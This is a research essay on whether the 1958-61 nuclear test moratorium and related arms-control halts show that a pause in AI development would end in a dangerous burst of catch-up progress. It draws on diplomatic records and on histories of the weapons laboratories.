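# Arms-control moratoria that ended in rapid breakout, as precedents for AI pauses

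## What an overhang is and what a historical precedent would have to show

A moratorium is an agreed or declared halt to an activity, usually temporary and often without a treaty. The best-known one in arms control began in 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. It ended in September 1961 with a burst of tests. Cortright (2025), in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, counts 59 Soviet tests in about three months, against 10 American underground tests in the whole year. The leading naval powers also limited their fleets by treaty from 1922, then rearmed after the limits lapsed in 1936. Opponents of slowing AI development sometimes cite both episodes to argue that an AI pause (a halt or cap on developing more capable AI systems, by one country or by agreement among several) would store up progress and then release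 it in a dangerous jump.

"Overhang" usually means the gap that opens, during a pause, between what developers are doing and what the available inputs and knowledge would allow. An input is something the limited activity depends on and that may keep improving during the pause. The main input for AI is compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run their systems; for aircraft carriers, one input is aircraft engines. Catch-up growth is progress after the pause that is faster than before it and moves back towards the old trend. The technology analyst Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, uses "overhang" in nearly the opposite sense, for gaps that open because AI models improve so quickly and that a slowdown would shrink.

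The question became practical in the second half of 2026. In July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, then called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but ruled out a halt to training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but set out principles for a law that would slow the leading companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead drafts terms on which states would halt dangerous advances altogether.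 The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America cannot pause because China will not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026), though the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents. All of these proposals would gain time, but if the overhang argument is right, one drawback would be a burst of rapid progress when the limit ends.

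### The overhang argument

In the overhang argument, a limit freezes AI capability at some level while the inputs keep improving, because the limit covers finished AI systems but not chip factories. When the limit ends, developers apply several years of unused improvements at once, so capability rises much faster than it did before the pause until it is back near the old trend. AI Impacts' 2023 essay *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* states this clearly, using the example of a worldwide five-year ban that is then lifted completely. The harm in that example comes from the faster pace, which would give safety researchers less time to work with the most capable systems and society less time to get used to one level of AI before the next arrived.

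The compute that developers use to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to earlier measurements cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026). If available compute kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause, developers would have sixteen times as much at the end. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because bigger budgets drove part of the past growth and some of that money might go elsewhere once companies could no longer train larger models.

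A larger input raises capability only once developers can use it. Suppose, for illustration, that the input doubles yearly and each doubling adds one step of capability, so capability rises one step a year before the pause. After a two-year pause, the overhang is two steps. If developers need six months to put the new inputs to work, capability climbs two and a half steps in that half-year, five times the old pace, and returns to the old trend. If they need two years, it climbs four steps in that time, twice the old pace. If each generation of systems takes a year to build whatever the inputs, because the builders have to learn from one before they can design the next, there is no catch-up growth and every later step arrives two years late. The overhang is the same size in all three cases, but how fast developers can absorb it differs. History might be most useful for estimating that speed,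 because a chart of chip performance doesn't show it.

The second step is also open to doubt. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of the processors they use, and AI Impacts argues that a ban on AI progress would therefore weaken the demand that pays for better ones. How far this holds depends on what the limit forbids. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Those customers would go on paying for chips, and as soon as the pause ended, companies could turn their whole stock, by then much larger, back to research. Continued revenue makes this kind of pause look cheap while it lasts, but it would probably also build up more of an overhang than a pause that stopped chip purchases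 as well.

Knowledge accumulates too. An earlier forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, divides the overhang into investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. A limit can hold back one of these while the others keep growing. For example, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a delay, with research continuing, sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is a little higher. If that is roughly right, a company that stops one activity and continues the rest recovers nearly all the lost time.

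The third step assumes that the limit ends completely. AI Impacts points out that governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules that keep some of the restrictions. A gradual release would let developers use up the overhang over years. It also matters whether speed itself is dangerous. In Gan's model, a lab that resumes after a pause moves faster but still arrives later than it would have without the pause, and the extra speed adds risk only if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

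Under an arms-control agreement, unlike a simple ban, a party may leave early or cheat. Breakout is a rapid move past a limit, through open withdrawal, expiry or secret violation. Breakout time is how long a party would need, from the decision to break the limit, to reach a specified capability. The response window is the time a complying party has to discover the breakout and answer it before losing its position. An overhang affects all of these because a party with better inputs needs less time to reach any given level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives a response window that shrinks as compute grows during a pause. Overhang and breakout are still distinct, since a state with nothing stored can break out of a limit slowly and at great expense, and a large overhang can go unused for years because nobody chooses to exploit it.

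### Where a burst can come from

The overhang argument predicts a rush of tests or shipbuilding after a limit ends. But at least four things can produce such a rush, and they have different implications for an AI pause.

| Source of the burst | Under an arms limit | Under an AI pause | Stored during the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved inputs | Better aircraft engines for the next carriers | More chips, and better ones | Yes |
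| Designs and plans prepared during the limit | Warhead designs waiting for a test | Training methods worked out on small models | Yes |
| A preserved stock or industrial capacity | Test sites, shipyards and trained crews | Data centres and research staff kept busy on other work | Yes |
| Greater effort caused by a new threat | A larger military budget as war approaches | A crash programme against a rival | No |

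Only the first three are stored capability. The fourth is new money and new labour, which would have produced much the same rush if there had never been a limit, because a government that fears a war builds warships whether or not a treaty has just expired. To attribute the rush to the treaty, one has to estimate how many ships the same government would have built under the same threat if there had been no treaty.

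The dates of decisions help separate stored progress from other causes of a breakout. A weapon that designers finished during the moratorium and fired in the first weeks after it counts as stored progress, but a shipyard that a legislature funded two years after the treaty lapsed does not. In practice the causes mix, because frightened governments spend new money through the laboratories and yards they have kept open. Arms controllers use "readiness" to mean maintaining the staff, sites, instruments and plans that let a halted activity restart quickly. Readiness alone explains a quick restart at roughly the old pace, but a much faster pace also requires a backlog, better inputs or more effort.

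The fourth source can still count against a limit in one way. A sudden breakout by one side may itself be the new threat, in which case the other side's crash programme results from how the limit ended. That would be a real harm from a failed AI pause, perhaps a serious one. But it would come from distrust, and the remedies for distrust (inspection, notice before withdrawal) would do nothing about a growing stock of chips.

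### What a precedent must pass

AI Impacts went looking for overhangs in the history of technology and needed a rule for recognising one. Its method translates into four tests.

A precedent has to show a clear trend before the pause. Military activity often rises and falls sharply from year to year with budgets and crises, and when it does, a faster pace after the pause means little.

The pause has to come from outside the technology, through a treaty, a law or a war. Progress sometimes stalls at a technical obstacle and then speeds up once engineers get past it, as happened with optical fibre when its next generation needed three design changes at once. A chart of that progress looks exactly like an overhang, but we can't learn anything about policy from it because no policy held the technology back.

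Growth has to be faster after the pause than before it, on the same measure. Resumption alone is not enough, even if it looks dramatic after years of inactivity.

Finally, what accumulated during the pause has to explain the faster growth. This is the hardest of the four conditions to check, and it requires records of who prepared what and when, not just counts of tests or ships. Few cases meet all four conditions. Among several hundred charts, AI Impacts found only one case of an outside pause followed by faster growth, and it was only a partial one.

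Arms-control cases are also harder to interpret than most civilian ones because the parties themselves decide when the limit ends. A government preparing to resume testing will tend to wait until it has something worth testing. A government that feels newly threatened may leave the agreement and expand its forces in the same month, for the same reason. In both situations the end of the limit and the burst have a common cause, so their sequence is weaker evidence than it seems that the limit caused the burst. An expiry date fixed years in advance reduces this problem somewhat but doesn't remove it, because parties can see the date coming and choose whether to renew.

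### Three different findings

Even a case that passes may show any of three things, which writers who use the precedents tend to confuse. A hypothetical programme carries out 10 tests a year, halts for three years and then resumes. Without the halt, it would have carried out 40 tests by the end of the fourth year.

Suppose a programme that carried out 10 tests a year pauses for three years, then carries out 25 in the year it resumes. That is a surge, at two and a half times the old rate, but the programme is still 15 tests short of where it would have been, so the pause has still delayed it. With 40 tests in that year, the programme is back on its old trend and the delay has vanished. With 60, it has done 20 more tests than it would have done without the pause.

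Each result would mean something different for AI. Bunching would mean that a pause provides extra time but makes the period afterwards more hurried than usual, so the case for pausing depends on how people use the time and how much harm the hurry does. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk, and a bunched restart would preserve much of that gain. A full return to trend would be worse, because the added time would be gone by the end and society would have gone through the same changes faster. The pause would still have some value, because safety researchers would keep whatever they had learned during it. Only the third result, a level above the old trend, would show that a limit had led to more of the dangerous activity than no limit would have. Stored capability ordinarily can't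 explain that result by itself, because it runs out once activity is back on trend, so something else must also have pushed the effort up.

The invented example also counts tests, which measures activity rather than progress. A weapons laboratory might learn less from sixty tests of minor variations than from six of a new design, just as a long list of new AI models might contain no real advance. Whether the Soviet series of 1961 made up for lost time therefore depends on the purpose of the tests as well as their number.

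## Government records: how the 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium began, held and ended

The American, Soviet and British governments each announced their own halt to testing in 1958, without signing an agreement. Each set its own conditions, which changed several times before the Soviet Union resumed testing. How far the moratorium caused the burst of tests that followed depends partly on whether Soviet leaders resumed because untested designs had piled up or because of the Berlin crisis.

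Many American memoranda are now available through the State Department's Office of the Historian and other archives, and they record officials speaking more frankly than they did in public. Historians have also worked through British files. The evidence on Soviet motives is thinner, consisting mainly of what American analysts inferred at the time and a few remarks by Soviet officials.

### Three separate pledges

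On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, announced a unilateral halt to nuclear testing and called on the United States and Britain to follow. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a set of case studies for the American research organisation CNA, points out that Moscow had just finished one series of tests and that Washington was about to start another. The halt did little to disrupt Soviet work, since the scientists would have spent the next months analysing results and preparing new tests anyway, whereas the United States would have had to cancel a scheduled series. The Soviet government also kept the right to resume if the Americans went ahead with their tests. President Dwight Eisenhower complained to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the promise came in bold headlines and the exception in small type.

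Moscow's desire for a lasting ban is harder to explain, because the United States led in weapons design and a freeze would have preserved its lead. McDonnell finds this puzzling. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, includes one guess from the time. Philip Farley of the State Department wrote in March 1958 that the Soviets probably saw a ban as a way to stop a fourth country from getting the bomb while giving up fairly little themselves, and that it would also help them resist China's requests for nuclear weapons.

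American officials disagreed about who would gain from a test halt. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, expected it to hurt the United States unless it came with inspection and wider disarmament measures. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe thought that by the end of 1958 the United States would be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon, though its smaller and lighter designs could still be improved. James Killian, the president's science adviser, therefore concluded that a halt would favour the Americans. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, cared more about the politics and argued that as long as the United States insisted on testing, people abroad would blame it for the arms race and put no pressure on the Soviet Union.

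That summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be policed. They proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts, which they thought would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower had made his decision by 18 August and announced it on 22 August, the day after the experts finished. He offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) later repeated the offer word for word.

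All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that as early as 10 July, Eisenhower was inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, to add any further tests it really needed to the series then under way. The Soviet Union fired two more devices on 1 and 3 November, after the American pledge had taken effect. Eisenhower protested in public but didn't order tests in response, and remarked privately that there had been "more testing than thinking". Because of this rush, testing in the last months of 1958 is a poor guide to the normal pace before the pause.

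The Soviet tests that autumn also ended the unilateral halt that Moscow had declared in March, since the Americans had gone ahead with their own series. Lay's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 382d (Special) Meeting* records that the National Security Council discussed in October how quickly the Soviets had restarted. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, thought they had probably been ready to continue testing when they announced the suspension, and Eisenhower inferred that they had a good organisation on the ground. Three years before the burst of 1961, then, the Soviet programme had shown that it could restart quickly after a declared halt. Readiness alone probably explains the 1958 restart, because six months is too short for much of a backlog to build up.

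### Hardtack II and the argument over inspection

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. Seismographs may therefore detect an event without showing whether it was an explosion or an earthquake, and the only way to be sure is to inspect the site. The number of inspections a treaty needs depends on how many events cannot be identified from seismograph readings.

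Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as secretary of state, later told colleagues that the Geneva experts had relied largely on a single underground shot, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*. In October 1958 the United States fired several more in a series called Hardtack II, partly to find out how well seismographs could tell explosions from earthquakes. The results were discouraging, and on 5 January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that the threshold was about 20 kilotons rather than five. An Air Force unit that tracked foreign nuclear tests had reported that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had believed, and that the Soviet Union had more earthquakes of the relevant size. Both findings raised the expected number of suspicious events. Eisenhower concluded that a treaty would need many more monitoring stations or would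 have to leave out weapons below 20 kilotons.

The estimates then got worse. In July 1959 Killian's successor, George Kistiakowsky, told Eisenhower that about 1,715 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union matched a half-kiloton explosion. Unless inspectors visited all of them, he said, they had a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation had also worked out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. If the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 200, a 100-kiloton explosion would look like a half-kiloton one. Hiding just ten kilotons would have taken a hole of about a million cubic metres. The physicist Robert Bacher, who led a review of the problem, doubted that anyone would do it, but he reported that the theory had survived severe scrutiny.

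Part of this alarm rested on a mistake. Burr and Montford explain that the Air Force unit had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet delegates rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that several years passed before American scientists found the error. By 1962, when the moratorium was already over, a research programme called Vela had shown that far fewer natural shocks could be confused with explosions.

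The dispute in Geneva had meanwhile become one about how many inspections to allow. The Soviet negotiators at first wanted the right to veto any inspection. In 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed annual quota instead, arguing that even a small number would deter cheating because any violator would have to fear a visit. Some American officials, including Herter, thought similarly and were prepared to accept an imperfect system, but the official American position was that the number should follow from the seismic data. In July 1960 the Soviets offered three inspections a year, against a Western proposal of 20. The Americans and British came down to as few as 12 in the spring of 1961. By January 1963 Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five, but the Soviets still wouldn't go above three.

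Moscow said that inspectors would be spies. The claim had some basis, since Eisenhower valued a treaty partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. If he meant this, the Soviet Union had a reason to refuse inspection even without intending to cheat, and better seismographs would not have removed that reason.

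### From a pledge to a habit

In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the American halt to the end of the year to give the talks more time. The Soviet government replied that it would not test as long as the United States and Britain did not. Technical talks that autumn went badly. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, reported that Soviet scientists privately accepted American claims about muffled explosions but denied them in public sessions.

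At the end of December Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse, announcing that the United States was free to resume testing but would continue to hold off voluntarily. From the start of 1960, the moratorium consisted of an American policy that the president could change at any time and a Soviet promise that depended on that policy. McDonnell adds that Eisenhower had secretly approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT, and argues that such tests broke at least the spirit of the moratorium.

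France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and tested twice more that year. Strictly, this did not release Moscow from its promise, which according to McDonnell covered only American and British tests. But France was an American ally, so the West was still learning from explosions while the Soviet Union was not. It is unclear how much this mattered to Moscow, and American analysts did not mention it when they listed Soviet motives in September 1961.

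The negotiators came closest to a treaty in the spring of 1960. The United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones too small to identify reliably, below about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that all parties also stop the smaller tests for four or five years without verification, and Eisenhower agreed to a shorter period. He and Khrushchev were to settle the length of this unverified pause and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. The summit collapsed, and Eisenhower left the moratorium to his successor.

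John F. Kennedy had privately promised Eisenhower that he would respect any testing halt he inherited, and had said publicly that he would make one last effort to get a treaty. In an October 1960 letter, he had also said he would consider resuming underground tests if that effort failed. Two days after the election, an AEC commissioner called in a speech for an early return to underground weapons tests. Anyone in Moscow who read American newspapers had reason to think the United States might soon resume testing.

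### What each side expected in 1961

In January 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated how other countries would react if the United States tested first. They concluded that the Soviets would probably hold back for a while, to make the most of the propaganda, and then follow (Office of the Historian, *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The analysts expected the Soviets to want lighter and more efficient warheads, better low-yield weapons and data on very high-altitude explosions for use against missiles. The intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and the Joint Staff refused to endorse the estimate. The Joint Staff's director argued that American tests might instead force Moscow to accept controls.

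When the Geneva talks reopened in March, the Soviet delegation proposed that a three-member council oversee inspection, with one member for each bloc and one for the neutral countries, and that all three have to agree. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, set out the options in an April memorandum, preserved in the Office of the Historian's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. McCloy thought Moscow wanted to drag out the talks and keep the United States bound by an "unenforceable moratorium". But he also pointed out a drawback to resuming tests, which was that open testing on both sides would give the Soviets a new chance to overtake the Americans in fields where they lagged, without the risk of testing in secret.

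Intelligence analysts did not believe that the Soviets were testing in secret. McDonnell quotes their estimate of 25 April, in which they judged from Soviet motives that the prospect of political damage if caught had probably deterred the Soviets from any kind of nuclear testing. Six days earlier, when Kennedy's advisers raised the question, Allen Dulles had told them that detecting a low-yield Soviet test would be a matter of luck.

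In May 1961 Robert Komer, of the National Security Council staff, told Kennedy's national security adviser in *Comments on McNamara Briefing Paper on Nuclear Test Resumption* that the United States could not expect a great military gain if both sides tested. He thought the stronger argument for resuming tests was the growing risk of clandestine Soviet ones, and he noted that the Soviets' technical reasons for testing "are growing over time (just like ours)". This comes close to the overhang argument. On Komer's reasoning, a halt becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts, because each side accumulates more questions that only a test could answer and suspects the other of testing secretly to answer them.

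Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in early June. Khrushchev held to three inspections a year and a three-member council, and he renewed his threat to cut off Western access to West Berlin. Kennedy came home convinced that the Soviets had lost interest in a treaty. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told congressional leaders that the main question was now how to get out of the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible, and that Khrushchev had promised to start testing when the Americans did. A memorandum of 8 June between the State Department and its Moscow embassy suggested that if the United States did resume testing, it should neither confirm nor deny the tests, even when they became generally known.

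Even so, the American government was in no great hurry to resume testing. In July a panel of scientists led by Wolfgang Panofsky reported that it saw no urgent technical need to test and that the United States would keep a degree of superiority for some time without testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed strongly. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recommended preparations, and on 27 July Kennedy agreed to prepare for tests no earlier than 1962. In early August he said that the country should clearly resume "fairly soon" but worried about the reaction at the United Nations. On 1 August the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to promise the House of Commons another 12 months without tests (Hansard, 1961).

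### The Soviet announcement

At 7 p.m. in Washington on 30 August 1961, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing. American intelligence had picked up the news in advance, and the White House condemned the decision about two hours after the announcement, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that evening. The first explosion, an atmospheric test, followed on 1 September, and American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once.

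Kennedy and Macmillan responded on 3 September by offering a ban on atmospheric tests without international inspection. Khrushchev formally rejected the offer on 9 September, but Kennedy had already ordered underground tests to resume after learning of the third Soviet explosion. The first American test took place on 15 September. Kennedy had wanted it to be bigger than the first Soviet one, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons. He wasn't sure he had made the right decision. "What choice did we have?" he asked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, saying that the Soviets had spat in American eyes three times. The quick American restart was therefore mainly a political response to the Soviet one, as the Panofsky panel's finding also suggests.

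American agencies completed their estimate of Soviet motives on 7 September, six days after the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) describes growing military reasons to test, followed by a political trigger. Soviet designers had more and more technical reasons to test, the most urgent probably being missile defence, and Khrushchev had said that his military leaders were pressing for it. In the spring, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August they could see that Washington had not decided to resume.

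The Soviets had tried to put pressure on the West over Berlin with a display of aircraft, a halt to troop reductions and a larger defence budget, but the Western position had not changed. The analysts thought that Khrushchev then turned to nuclear tests as a more forceful demonstration, and that he probably decided in late July. Preparations at the test sites had been going on for many months. They suspected that he timed the announcement to come before a conference of neutral countries opened in Belgrade and condemned new tests by either side.

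The agencies were unusually united. The CIA's copy of *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) lists the Air Force and Joint Staff intelligence chiefs among those who concurred, although both had rejected the January estimate. But the agencies also admitted that they didn't yet know enough about the Soviet tests to determine their purpose.

On 8 September Igor Usatchev, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations, gave an American counterpart a broadly similar explanation. He called Soviet military activity a reaction to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme, and complained that the United States had carried out many more tests than the Soviet Union. As a diplomat explaining an unpopular decision, he was not a neutral witness, but a government trying only to look strong would be unlikely to complain about an American lead.

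### British reluctance

Britain's experience suggests that a halt does not always build up pressure to resume testing. Richard Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* (*The Historical Journal*, 2026) finds that the British government was very reluctant to test again, and that neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for it. His earlier conference paper, *‘So sophisticated and so barbarous’*, reports that Macmillan literally prayed for a test ban and that even the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston worked in support of one.

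Britain nevertheless agreed to test underground in Nevada and to let the Americans use its site at Christmas Island in the Pacific for atmospheric tests. The February 1962 announcement said that the state of nuclear development would justify any further tests needed "for purely military reasons" (Hansard, 1962). Moore concludes from the archives that the British government found it convenient to present testing as a technical necessity, when its real purpose was to support the United States.

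The British case is an imperfect comparison because British scientists had another source of progress while they weren't testing. In 1958 Eisenhower had agreed to share weapons design information with Britain, partly to secure its participation in the moratorium. Still, three years without tests did not by themselves produce a strong demand for more tests. Moore's finding is also a reason to be cautious about the Soviet case, where much of the evidence for military need is what officials said their generals wanted.

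### Weighing the explanations

McDonnell emphasizes verification most. In his account, the Hardtack II results undermined the American belief that a ban could be policed, and the Americans then demanded more inspections than Moscow would accept. This explains well why there was no treaty, but it explains the Soviet breakout less well, because the halt lasted more than two and a half years after Killian's briefing and the side that had resisted inspection ended it. Inspectors looking for small hidden explosions could not have stopped a government from announcing large open ones. A treaty might have made that politically harder, but not by improving detection.

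Each side had reason to expect the other to test first, and that expectation probably encouraged the Soviets to get their test sites ready. But if the September estimate is right, the expectation doesn't explain Khrushchev's decision to resume testing, because he gave the order after he had seen that the Americans were not about to test. He may still have thought that they would test within a year, as they were in fact planning to, and seen little value in waiting.

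The remaining explanations are military need and Berlin, which the September estimate combined. Military need fits the long preparations and most supports the overhang argument, since the demand for tests had grown during the halt. The Berlin crisis fits the timing, because a government that only wanted better warheads could have waited a few more months for the Americans to break the moratorium and then tested with far less criticism. Most plausibly, the halt had created a strong Soviet wish to test, and the Berlin crisis determined when Khrushchev acted on it. Without the crisis, the Soviet Union might well have resumed testing in 1962, after the United States.

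American records can't confirm this, and the late July date for Khrushchev's decision is an inference. If he decided earlier in the summer, before the Western military preparations over Berlin, those preparations can't have prompted him, and military need becomes the more important cause. The records also don't show whether he ever meant the halt to last. The months of site preparation might have been insurance against an American restart, as the analysts assumed, or part of a plan to resume whatever the Americans did. It is also uncertain whether the Soviets tested in secret. In April 1961 the analysts thought it unlikely, but in September they still allowed that some of the new explosions might be following up the results of hidden tests.

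## Laboratory records: what each side prepared or lost while testing stopped

The diplomatic papers leave it unclear how much of the Soviet burst of tests in 1961 came from work done during the halt. Histories of the laboratories and test sites are more useful, because they date construction, staff cuts and some of the designs. Historians know far more about the American side. Soviet participants began to publish freely only in the late 1980s, and much of what they wrote is memoir. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) follows the American test organisation almost month by month. William Ogle, a physicist, led the test division at Los Alamos, the older of the two American weapons laboratories, and served as scientific deputy to the commanders of the Pacific tests. He interviewed more than 70 participants for the book, which four colleagues completed after his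 death.

### Soviet preparations

The largest Soviet tests took place on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports, citing Russian publications, that the military created a large new area there during the moratorium, especially for explosions of around 100 megatons (100 million tons of TNT). Miners also began digging tunnels for underground tests in 1960. The navy had held manoeuvres at the site every autumn from 1957, firing missiles, torpedoes and shells, mostly with conventional explosives, so many of its crews probably stayed in practice when nuclear tests stopped.

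The Soviet method of testing also made a restart easier. In most atmospheric tests on Novaya Zemlya, a bomber dropped the device by parachute. Most of the devices were stored at an air base about 1,000 kilometres away, where the heavy bombers were also stationed. A new series therefore needed aircraft, crews and instruments, but not a fleet or a new island base.

The timetable of the 50-megaton bomb tested on 30 October 1961 suggests that it was a new project rather than progress stored up during the moratorium. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) dates the start of the project to 10 July, when Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume that autumn. Someone at the meeting proposed a 100-megaton bomb, and Khrushchev seized on the idea. Sixteen weeks later an aircraft dropped the weapon, which the designers had altered to give half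 its full yield. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who managed the project, was still making changes a few days before the test. In *Tsar-Bomb Is 50*, Veselovsky (2011), a veteran of the laboratory, recalls that it built two copies in record time, one of them for rehearsals.

The team reused a casing from a giant bomb that the government had abandoned in the 1950s, and a general approach that two of its members had tested in February 1958. According to one of the designers, Sakharov and others worked out the basic scheme after reading foreign press reports about enormous bombs in May 1960. Only that scheme counts as progress made during the moratorium, because the casing and the approach were older and the detailed design and manufacture came after Khrushchev had decided to end the halt. When the Soviet government announced on 30 August that it had "worked out designs" for bombs of up to 100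 megatons, the team had been working for seven weeks.

The July meeting also shows that Khrushchev had decided by the 10th to resume testing, earlier than American analysts guessed and before Kennedy announced his main military measures over Berlin on 25 July. This timing strengthens the case that military need was a cause, although Wellerstein still considers the Berlin crisis the real cause.

Work on most of the other devices in the series probably began before 10 July, since it is hard to see how the laboratories could have designed and built dozens of them after that date. In October a new submarine fired two nuclear torpedoes off Novaya Zemlya, and Khalturin and colleagues describe the second shot as the final test of a model that the navy then adopted. This seems to be a real case of backlog, since engineers had presumably kept developing the torpedo and the submarine during the halt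 and only the nuclear trial had to wait.

According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov was the only one at the July meeting to object openly, arguing that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security. He wanted the halt to continue, so he had a reason to play down the benefits of testing. But he knew the designs as well as anyone in the room, and in Wellerstein's account, Khrushchev's angry reply was about politics, not the designs.

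### How American readiness decayed

In August 1958 Eisenhower told the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon to stay able to test. Edward Teller, who directed Livermore, the newer of the two weapons laboratories, wanted to be able to resume under any circumstances. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought a test ban might benefit the United States and saw little point in being able to restart at once. He asked "what do a few months matter?", since by his account a design took four years to get from its test into the stockpile.

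The Pacific organisation lost the most. Joint Task Force 7, the military command that ran the tests there, relied on about 60 service personnel at Los Alamos who found out what each group of experimenters needed and turned the answers into requests for transport and buildings. A study group of three senior officers recommended abolishing this unit to save money, and it closed on 31 August 1959. Ogle says this was probably "the single biggest loss to testing capability" of the period. At the end of 1958 the army had about 1,000 people at Eniwetok, the main proving ground in the Marshall Islands. A year later it had 20. In July 1960 the AEC handed the atoll over to a missile range.

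The United States spent little on readiness for atmospheric tests, partly because budgets were tight. The State Department also didn't want to use Eniwetok again, because the Marshall Islands were a United Nations trust territory and the islanders had appealed to the UN to prevent further tests. And by April 1959 the AEC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House all wrongly expected that any new American tests would take place underground or in deep space, because public fear of fallout would lead to at least a ban on atmospheric testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere in 1961.

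Ogle records how much notice American planners thought they would need, or were aiming for, at various times.

| Kind of test | When planners gave the figure | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric, at Eniwetok while the site was still in working order | January 1959 | 3 months |
| Atmospheric, over the open sea south of Hawaii | January 1959 | About 5 months |
| Atmospheric, at Eniwetok after mothballing | August 1959 | 12 months |
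| High-altitude, from Johnston Island in the Pacific | Mid-1959 | 18 months |
| Underground, in Nevada | Mid-1959 | 90 days (a target) |
| Four underground shots planned by Livermore | Early 1960 | 40 to 50 days (a target) |

The figure for Eniwetok quadrupled in little more than six months, although knowledge about weapons had not changed. Other tasks also had long lead times. For example, the Air Force squadron that flew through radioactive clouds to collect samples normally began planning and training six months to a year before a test series.

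In Nevada, planners had shorter readiness targets but kept changing course. Early in 1960 General Alfred Starbird, the AEC's director of military applications, released $3.3 million for construction at Livermore's sites and $700,000 for work on shafts for Los Alamos. Officials opened the drilling contractors' bids on 26 April. On 9 May, two days after Eisenhower publicly announced the Vela research on detecting explosions, officials agreed to cancel the work, and the AEC moved the money and most of the tunnels to Vela. Livermore warned that firing Vela shots in its tunnels would add months to its readiness time of 40 to 50 days. From June 1960 until early 1961 the AEC budgeted nothing for weapons-test readiness in Nevada. When Livermore asked in April 1961 to begin installing cables and instruments, officials in Washington rejected the request as too politically sensitive.

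Most of the scientists stayed employed but worked on other projects. Los Alamos moved most of its test staff to Rover, a project to build a nuclear rocket engine. Rover gave the engineers, the radiochemists and the cloud-sampling squadron work close to their old jobs. One measurement group split up, and for some time Los Alamos was in danger of losing an important kind of test measurement. Some people left government service. *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer* (Shelton, 1992) is the memoir of a senior test scientist who resigned from the Defense Department during the moratorium to work for an aircraft company and returned as a contractor after September 1961.

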